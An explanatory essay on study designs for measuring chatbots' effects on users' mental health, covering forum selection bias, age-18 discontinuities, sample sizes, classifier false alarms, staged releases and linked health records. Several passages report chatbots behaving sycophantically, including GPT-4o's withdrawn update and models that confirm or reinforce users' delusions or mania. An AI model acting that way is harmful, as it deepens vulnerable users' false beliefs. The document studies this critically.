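Forum posts about a chatbot update come from people who felt strongly enough to write, so even a researcher who reads every post can't tell what share of users the update distressed. Suppose an update distresses 2,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users. Half of the distressed users post about it, and so does one in 100 of the others. The forum then has 1,000 distressed posters and 980 others, so 51 percent of posters are distressed, compared with 2 percent of users. The forum would look almost the same if the update had distressed 10,000 users, or 10 percent, and one in ten of them had posted.

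The protest over GPT-4o provides only limited evidence. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users, then brought it back for paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o, which came from just 381 accounts. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks.

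*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Naito calls the event a natural experiment, but the sample has no unaffected group. The gap between the two languages might reflect a cultural difference in how people relate to chatbots, or only a difference in who posts about them in each language.

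*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) helps with timing because it covers a longer period. It analyzes 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for therapy, became steadily more common after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, the same period in which most of the Vanderbilt psychosis cases appeared. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and other changes could also have contributed, since OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024 and a new voice mode in July.

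In the week after GPT-5 arrived, 27 percent of posts on the forum complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 30 percent of those complaints involved emotional use, although only about 2 percent of messages concerned companionship and emotional issues, according to OpenAI. Dai and colleagues take this mismatch as some evidence that the impact was large, but it would also arise if emotional users were much more likely than others to post.

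Selection can also make chatbots look good. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) found that many members of a Reddit community for people with AI partners reported benefits and few reported harm, though grief over model updates was one of six main themes. They analyzed the community's 1,506 top-ranked posts, and members of a supportive community may well upvote happy stories.

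### Losing a chatbot and having one

Even a perfect measure of users' distress after a chatbot is removed would not show whether they had been better or worse off with it. The table gives invented well-being scores, from 0 to 10, for two users who lose a chatbot on the same day.

| | If they had never used it | While using it | A month after losing it | A year after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
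| User whom the chatbot harmed | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| User whom the chatbot helped | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Both users' scores fall from 6 to 5 in the first month without the chatbot. A researcher who stopped measuring then would conclude that the chatbot had been good for both of them, but it had lowered the first user's score by one point and raised the second's by two. Smokers also often feel worse in the weeks after they quit, and this isn't evidence that smoking was good for them.

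Distress after a loss is better evidence of attachment. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, they rated their expected mourning at 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. In another study, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their companion. The average mourning score was 51 among those randomly assigned to imagine that it had turned cold and 8 among those who imagined no change. When the cold scenario included an option to return to the old version, the average was 39. Because assignment was random, the scenarios caused these differences, but the scores measure what people expect to feel, which may not match what they would feel.

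The way a chatbot disappears probably matters too. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT users who agreed to give up AI for two weeks became less lonely. Most had used it for practical tasks, and they knew when they would get it back. Someone whose companion chatbot changes overnight has none of these advantages. A government that bans companion chatbots should therefore expect some distress at first, even if the ban does good in the long run. It would need to follow people for many months to find out whether the ban helped.

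### What a model change can test

After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, its users still had a chatbot. Comparing their well-being before and after the change would therefore test one design against another, as Kirk's trial did, rather than the effect of having a chatbot at all.

The most promising case was the April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The effect was like starting and stopping a drug in a huge number of people at once. If conversations about persecution had become longer during those days and shorter again afterwards, a gradual trend could hardly explain the change. No published study appears to have tested this or measured users' well-being. Most of the harms that critics describe would also take longer than a few days to develop.

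The August change is harder to interpret because the models differed in several ways. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested users' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times with each of three models, and had software score the replies from 1 to 10:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
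| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. If users' mental health had changed in August 2025, better crisis recognition, less cautious advice and the loss of a familiar companion could all have contributed, some by helping users and others by harming them. Users may still have been right that the new model was less warm, because automated scores may miss what people noticed and the test used GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o.

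Comparing paying users, who got GPT-4o back, with free users, who did not, would reintroduce selection bias, because the people who missed it most had a reason to start paying. Naito also points out that OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without announcing it, so a study lasting several weeks could mix the effects of different versions without the researchers knowing.

### Comparing teenagers on either side of 18

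On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited these chats to two hours a day (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*) and set 25 November as the deadline for ending them. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters (K-12 Dive).

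The rule lends itself to a regression discontinuity, the design that Barnes and colleagues used at age 16 in Australia. A researcher plots distress against age, fits one line to people under 18 and another to people over 18, and measures the gap between the lines at the eighteenth birthday:

effect of the rule's cut-off = average distress just above 18 − average distress just below 18

Distress should jump at 18 if the chats do harm and drop if they help. A drop is plausible, because some of the users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) objected that teenagers go to companion apps mostly for comfort and creativity, and that age limits take this away along with the sexual content. No published study appears to have estimated the change at 18.

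False ages threaten the comparison between people just under and just over 18. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily people can sign up to Character.AI with a false age, and mentions anecdotal reports that minors still get in. If researchers take true ages from a survey or birth register, these false sign-ups only make the jump in chatbot use at 18 smaller. If they use the ages people gave the company, a 16-year-old who lied counts as an adult, so the two groups are no longer alike. An unusually large number of accounts with a stated age just over 18 would be a warning sign.

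Teenagers can also switch chatbots. If a 17-year-old moves from Character.AI to ChatGPT, Character.AI's records will show that they stopped using it, but their total chatbot use may not have changed. Researchers would need to ask about use of every chatbot, not just the one with the rule.

At around 18, people also leave school, start jobs and, in many countries, can legally buy alcohol. Researchers can account for these changes by also measuring the jump at 18 in years before the rule. Suppose distress rose by 0.3 points at 18 in 2024 and by 0.4 points in early 2026. If the other changes mattered equally in both years, they account for 0.3 points of the 2026 rise and the rule for 0.1.

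That correction fails when another change takes effect at the same age. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for minors. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that several of those protections did not work, but the launch could still affect a comparison at 18. The clearest period for studying Character.AI's rule is therefore the nine months before the launch. Even a result from that period would apply to people close to 18 and might be quite wrong for 13-year-olds.

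Character.AI nearly provided a test in adults as well. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. In December it announced a buyer that would keep the service running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), though a court hearing was still to come. A closure would have cut off both adults and minors, but researchers could have learned from it only if they had already surveyed users.

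### How dilution hides an effect, and how to recover it

Bans rarely stop everyone. Suppose one cuts the share of teenagers who use companion chatbots from 30 to 20 percent, and using one raises distress by 1 point. Average distress then falls by only

(0.30 − 0.20) × 1 = 0.1 points,

because 70 percent of teenagers never used one and 20 percent still do. If distress scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, this is a change of 0.02 standard deviations. By the 16/*d*² rule, a simple comparison would need about 40,000 people per group to detect it reliably, whereas 400 per group would be enough to detect the full 1-point effect.

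To recover the effect of use, researchers divide one change by the other:

effect of use = change in average distress / change in share using = (−0.1) / (−0.10) = 1 point

This is called an instrumental-variable estimate, and the ban is the instrument. In the proposed trial of cutting back, researchers would calculate the effect per hour in the same way. At the age-18 cut-off, they would divide the jump in distress by the jump in use.

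The formula assumes that the parallel trends required by difference-in-differences hold for both distress and chatbot use. It also assumes that the ban noticeably reduces use, leads no one to start, and affects distress only by changing chatbot use. The last assumption is doubtful for a heavily publicized law. If news about the ban also prompted parents to pay more attention to their children, and this lowered average distress by another 0.05 points, the estimate would be 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 points instead of 1, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies every such error by ten.

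Even if all the assumptions hold, the result applies only to the teenagers who stopped because of the ban. The most attached teenagers are probably the most likely to lie about their age and keep using chatbots. If use raises distress by 1 point in the 10 percent who stop and by 4 points in the 20 percent who continue, the formula gives 1 point, although the average harm among the original users is (10 × 1 + 20 × 4)/30 = 3 points.

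### State laws as future tests

American states may soon provide better comparisons. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that legislators had introduced nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank and opposes blanket bans, warns that a patchwork of rules would make compliance harder. A patchwork is useful for researchers, however. If similar laws take effect at different times, states where the law has not yet started can serve as the comparison group, much as colleges without Facebook did.

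Researchers have already used staggered access to study an AI tool. The petition website Change.org released an AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australians got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses Australia as the comparison and estimates the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. A study of state laws should also report the effect of access, because legislators can change access but can't directly control use.

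States may be harder to compare than countries were in that study. A company might apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would leave no unaffected state. Legislators might also act after a cluster of local deaths, when distress is unusually high and likely to fall even without a new law. A law that requires a chatbot to remind users that it is not human is a different treatment from one that bars minors, so if the two were pooled, the average effect would not describe either one.

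The order in which laws start can mislead as well. Suppose a law lowers average distress by 1 point in its first year and by 2 points from its second. State A adopts it in year 2 and state B in year 3:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| State B | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Between years 2 and 3, distress falls by 1 point in both states. Because A's law was still taking effect, a researcher who uses state A as the comparison for state B will wrongly conclude that B's law did nothing. Comparing each state only with states that have no such law yet avoids this mistake, as long as some states without one remain.

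## Company data and the problem of rare outcomes

Suicide and psychosis are the most serious harms that people attribute to chatbots, and they are too rare for any trial so far to have measured. Companies such as OpenAI have enough users to study these outcomes. They also control which version of a chatbot each person gets and hold records of what people wrote.

### How many people a study of suicide needs

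Suppose that 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, roughly the American rate, and researchers want to know whether a chatbot raises that rate by 20 percent. The number of people they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

p₀ is the yearly risk without the chatbot, 0.00014, and p₁ is the risk with it, 0.000168. The terms in square brackets measure how much the outcome varies by chance in each group. For rare outcomes they almost equal the risks, so they add up to about 0.000308. The denominator is the square of the difference researchers hope to detect, so detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many people. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent if the chatbot has no effect, and the 0.84 gives researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The 16/*d*² rule used earlier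 is a simpler version of the same formula.

With these numbers, n is about 3.1 million people per group, followed for a year. Researchers would expect about 430 deaths in one group and 520 in the other. To detect a doubling of the risk, they would need about 170,000 people per group. To detect a 20 percent rise in new psychotic disorders, at the base rate given earlier, they would need about 1.6 million per group. The French trial of daily AI conversations had 12,365 participants in total.

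More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so even 6.2 million participants would be less than 1 percent of them. Researchers could make the study smaller by recruiting people at higher risk. If participants had 20 times the usual risk of suicide, about 154,000 per group would be enough to detect a 20 percent rise. But a company would first have to identify these people, and they are the ones a harmful chatbot could hurt most.

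### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one group. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two percentages correspond to at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

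We can't tell from a weekly figure how many people show such signs over a year. For suicidal planning, the yearly figure could range from 0.15 percent, if the same people showed signs every week, to 7.8 percent, if they were different people each week.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had made undesirable replies 65 to 80 percent less common. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, 92 percent of the new version's replies met the company's standards, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. These figures measure the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI did not report whether fewer users came to harm.

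*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the company, used software to label more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as affection or seeking support. It also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature over three months. Most of these users rarely or never showed most of the signs, while a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use rose over time for some and fell for others, and the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives caused the changes.

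Their study includes an unusually clear example of selection. In a sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common when people talked aloud as when they typed. But in the accompanying trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text and found no clear sign that voice draws out emotions. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional connection are more likely to choose voice.

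Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a similar analysis of its own users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models label 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe "reality distortion potential", which covers both confirming a delusional belief and giving the user fabricated information. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. In about 1 in 2,100 (0.048 percent), the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one.

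In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, users typically looked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation continued. Claude seldom invented information, and more often agreed too readily or sounded too certain. This fits the feedback argument, and unlike the donated logs that Moore's team studied, the conversations did not come from people who had reported harm. However, Sharma and colleagues were describing conversations that software had already picked out as distorted, so we can't tell from their description how often a chatbot agrees with a strange idea without any consequence.

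### Why these figures are not effects

All these percentages measure prevalence, which is how common something is among users or conversations. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would also need to know how the same people would have fared without it, or with a different version.

Two chatbots could each have 1.2 million users a week who are planning suicide and tell the chatbot so. Suppose that without the chatbots, 1.4 million of the first one's users and 1 million of the second's would have been planning suicide that week. The first chatbot would then be preventing crises and the second causing them, but both companies would publish the same figure.

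A change in prevalence over time is also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations became more common in feedback from Claude users between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. The new models may have caused the increase, but different people may also have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters.

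### When most alarms are false

Software that labels conversations in this way is called a classifier. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of the other conversations that it does not flag. When true cases are rare, most flags can be wrong, as in the example of the Reddit posts, and even a far more accurate classifier can have this problem.

Suppose 0.05 percent of users are in crisis, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.95 percent. Among a million users, 500 are in crisis, and the classifier flags 400 of them. It also flags 0.05 percent of the other 999,500, which is about 500 people. Of the roughly 900 people it flags, only 400, or 44 percent, are in crisis. The table shows how much this share depends on specificity.

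| Specificity | People in crisis flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 0.05% |
| 99.95% | 400 | 500 | 44% | 0.09% |
| 99.9% | 400 | 1,000 | 29% | 0.14% |
| 99% | 400 | 9,995 | 4% | 1.04% |

A company that simply reported the share of users flagged could publish 0.05 or 0.14 percent for the same population, depending on a difference in specificity of less than a tenth of a percentage point. To measure specificity that precisely, people would have to check tens of thousands of ordinary conversations by hand. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can significantly affect the numbers it reports.

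Published checks are much less precise. The medical information service epocrates describes a classifier for mental health conversations that researchers tested on 370 examples. Its sensitivity was 87 percent and its specificity 95 percent, and 67 percent of its flags were right. The last figure was that high only because about one in ten of the conversations were about mental health. If only 0.05 percent had been, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would have been right.

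Sharma's team reports that more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. By that standard, a classifier that rated a moderate case as severe would still count as agreeing, and a small share of such mistakes could greatly inflate the number of severe cases. It may also matter that Claude models rated Claude's conversations, since Claude looked worse in the SIM-VAIL audit when the patient and judge were not Anthropic models.

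### Randomizing who gets a new version

Anthropic could have found out whether its new models caused the rise in worrying conversations by releasing the models to a random half of its users first. Software companies already often release new versions in stages. If a company picks the first users at random, the release becomes a randomized trial with millions of participants, including the heavy users and high-risk people whom ordinary trials leave out.

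A staged release usually gives everyone the new version within weeks. To study slower harms, a company can hold a feature back from a small random group for a year and compare that group with everyone else. Because the comparison group is so large, chance variation in it hardly matters, and the held-back group can be smaller than in an even split. The held-back group would need about 1.4 million people to detect a 20 percent rise in suicide.

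The choice of feature determines what the experiment can show. Withholding the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations tests personalization. To test interactivity, the company would have to limit how much of the current conversation the chatbot uses. Many users would notice the chatbot forgetting what they had just told it, and some would leave. The company would have to keep tracking those who left, or the two groups it compared would no longer be alike.

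Companies can run smaller and faster experiments if they measure signs of distress instead of deaths. A company would need about 1.1 million people per group for one week to detect a 10 percent relative change in the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, using OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent as the baseline. To detect the same relative change in suicides, it would need nearly 12 million people per group for a year.

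Such signs can mislead because they depend on what people are willing to tell the chatbot. Suppose that 3,000 in every million users have suicidal thoughts in a given week, and half of them tell the chatbot. A new version lowers the number to 2,700, but it is easier to confide in, so 60 percent tell it. The company would count 1,620 people instead of 1,500, an apparent rise of 8 percent, even though the number of people with suicidal thoughts fell by 10 percent.

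Phang and colleagues think that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. This would leave out everyone who declines, possibly including the people at greatest risk, but even 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 10 million participants. Companies already change their chatbots for everyone without asking, so randomizing the order of a release arguably exposes nobody to anything new. I find that a fairly convincing reason not to require consent for a routine update, but it doesn't justify testing a version that the company suspects is harmful, or searching people's private conversations for signs of mental illness without their consent.

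### Comparing people with themselves before a crisis

Companies also know when each person used the chatbot, often to the minute. They could use this data for a case-crossover study, a design the epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991 to study what triggers heart attacks. It includes only people who had the outcome, and compares their exposure just before it with their exposure at an earlier time. Each person is compared with themselves, as when a patient stops and restarts a drug, so lasting traits can't explain a difference.

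In a hypothetical study, researchers compare 1,000 people's chatbot use in the three days before a psychotic episode with their use on the same days of the week a month earlier.

| | Heavy use a month earlier | No heavy use a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use just before the episode | 100 | 120 |
| No heavy use just before the episode | 60 | 720 |

The 820 people whose use was the same in both periods provide no information about whether a change in use matters. Of the rest, 120 were heavy users just before the episode but not a month earlier, and for 60 it was the other way around. The odds ratio is therefore 120/60 = 2, which suggests that heavy use doubles the risk of an episode in the days that follow.

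Early symptoms could produce the same table even if the chatbot had no effect. In that case, ordinary variation in use might put 60 people in each of the two groups whose use changed. Psychosis and mania often begin with sleepless nights and racing thoughts. If these symptoms led another 60 people to talk to a chatbot through the night just before their episode, the first group would grow to 120 and the odds ratio would be 2. The same method would wrongly suggest that showers trigger mania in people like Sarma's patient, who showers often when becoming manic.

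Moving the first period back, say to the third week before the episode, would help if the symptoms last only a few days. It would help less with a first psychotic episode, which often follows months of milder symptoms. Another check is to compare chatbot use with something else people do when they can't sleep, such as watching videos late at night. If both rose equally in the same days, sleeplessness would be the likelier explanation. If chatbot use rose much more, that would be some evidence against this explanation, although a frightened person may simply prefer something that replies. This comparison requires data from people's phones, since a chatbot company has data only on the use of its own product.

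The design can also miss harm. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for six hours a day all year is a heavy user in both periods, so they contribute nothing to the comparison, even if those hours slowly made them ill. The design suits brief triggers, such as one sleepless night of conversation.

Researchers also need to get the date of each crisis from hospitals or death registers, not from the chat logs. If a company identifies a crisis from what someone typed, that person was by definition using the chatbot at the time, so use will seem to rise before crises whatever effect the chatbot has.

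### Linking chat logs to health records

In January 2026, UCSF announced a study of this kind. Its researchers and colleagues at Stanford University planned to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness with their mental health histories and treatment records. This could improve on the donated logs, which come without medical records, and on the hospital studies from Tennessee and Denmark, which relied on doctors' notes. For example, if a record shows that a patient had stopped sleeping a week before the conversations became intense, the chatbot is less likely to have started the illness.

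Because everyone in it is a patient, the study can't show how much chatbot use raises the risk of becoming one. Sarma aims instead to find markers in chat logs that could predict a crisis. Companies might then restrict someone's access or alert a child's parents. A marker can be useful for this without being a cause, but it would produce false alarms. With the classifier in the example above, more than half of the parents alerted would have a child who was not in crisis.

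To estimate risk, researchers would have to link the records of a very large number of users, including those who stayed well. A trusted body, such as a national statistics office, could match users to health records through a coded version of their email address or phone number, remove the names, and let researchers analyse the data on a secure computer. If 10 million people agreed to this, researchers could expect about 1,400 suicides among them in a year at the rate given earlier, enough to compare many patterns of use.

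Consent is harder to get from some of the people who matter most to this research. Someone who believes that others are spying on them is unlikely to hand over their conversations, and someone in an acute episode may not be able to make the decision. If someone has died, researchers can have that person's consent only if it was given beforehand. Chat logs also contain private facts about friends and relatives who never consented.

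OpenAI and Anthropic protected privacy in their studies by having software label the conversations so that staff didn't have to read them, but this limited what they could learn. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow anyone from week to week. Phang and colleagues followed people over time but knew little about their lives outside ChatGPT. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the research also excluded users who said they were under 18, the group lawmakers worry about most.

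### When companies study themselves

A company that measures the effects of its chatbot risks producing evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. OpenAI already faces dozens of lawsuits, and Meta, according to court filings, stopped its research after finding that people felt better without Facebook. Publishing prevalence figures is safer because they don't show whether the chatbot caused the problems being counted.

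Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic published this even though it suggests that a safer chatbot may be less popular, so a company's research can have value despite a conflict of interest. But readers can see only the studies a company chose to run and release.

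As safeguards, researchers can preregister their studies, and the company can give up the right to block publication, as Meta did for the 2020 Facebook trial. Outsiders could also check a sample of the classifier's labels, with the users' permission.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give Transluce, an organization that tests AI models, some anonymized information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic. It also released a dataset describing these conversations and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so others can judge how independent it was. In its tests, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for older ones such as GPT-4o. The newer models' replies were much better, but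 these tests, like OpenAI's own, did not measure what happened to real users.

### What outside researchers can obtain by law

European law may soon give researchers a right to company data even when the company doesn't want to share it. On 31 August 2026, the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

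*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of data access under the DSA. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request data to study the service's risks and whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Other researchers, including those at nonprofit organizations, can collect data already public on the service. Public data will be of little use for studying delusions or suicide, because the relevant conversations are private.

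Even vetted researchers may not get the conversations they need. ChatGPT legally counts as a search engine because of its search function, for which OpenAI reported 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not settled the question. The decision also leaves out companion apps such as Replika, whose main purpose is emotional use.

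A right to request data doesn't let researchers make OpenAI randomize a release. But if the company has already randomized one, the records might be among the most valuable data researchers could request.

In the United States, researchers depend largely on what companies publish and users donate. The Human Line Project has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals, the largest such collection outside the companies, according to Mills Rodrigo. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since the start of 2026, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. New York's similar law lacks some of these reporting requirements. If companies report only how many crisis conversations they detect, California will get more prevalence figures, but with the same uncertainty about how many detections are false alarms.
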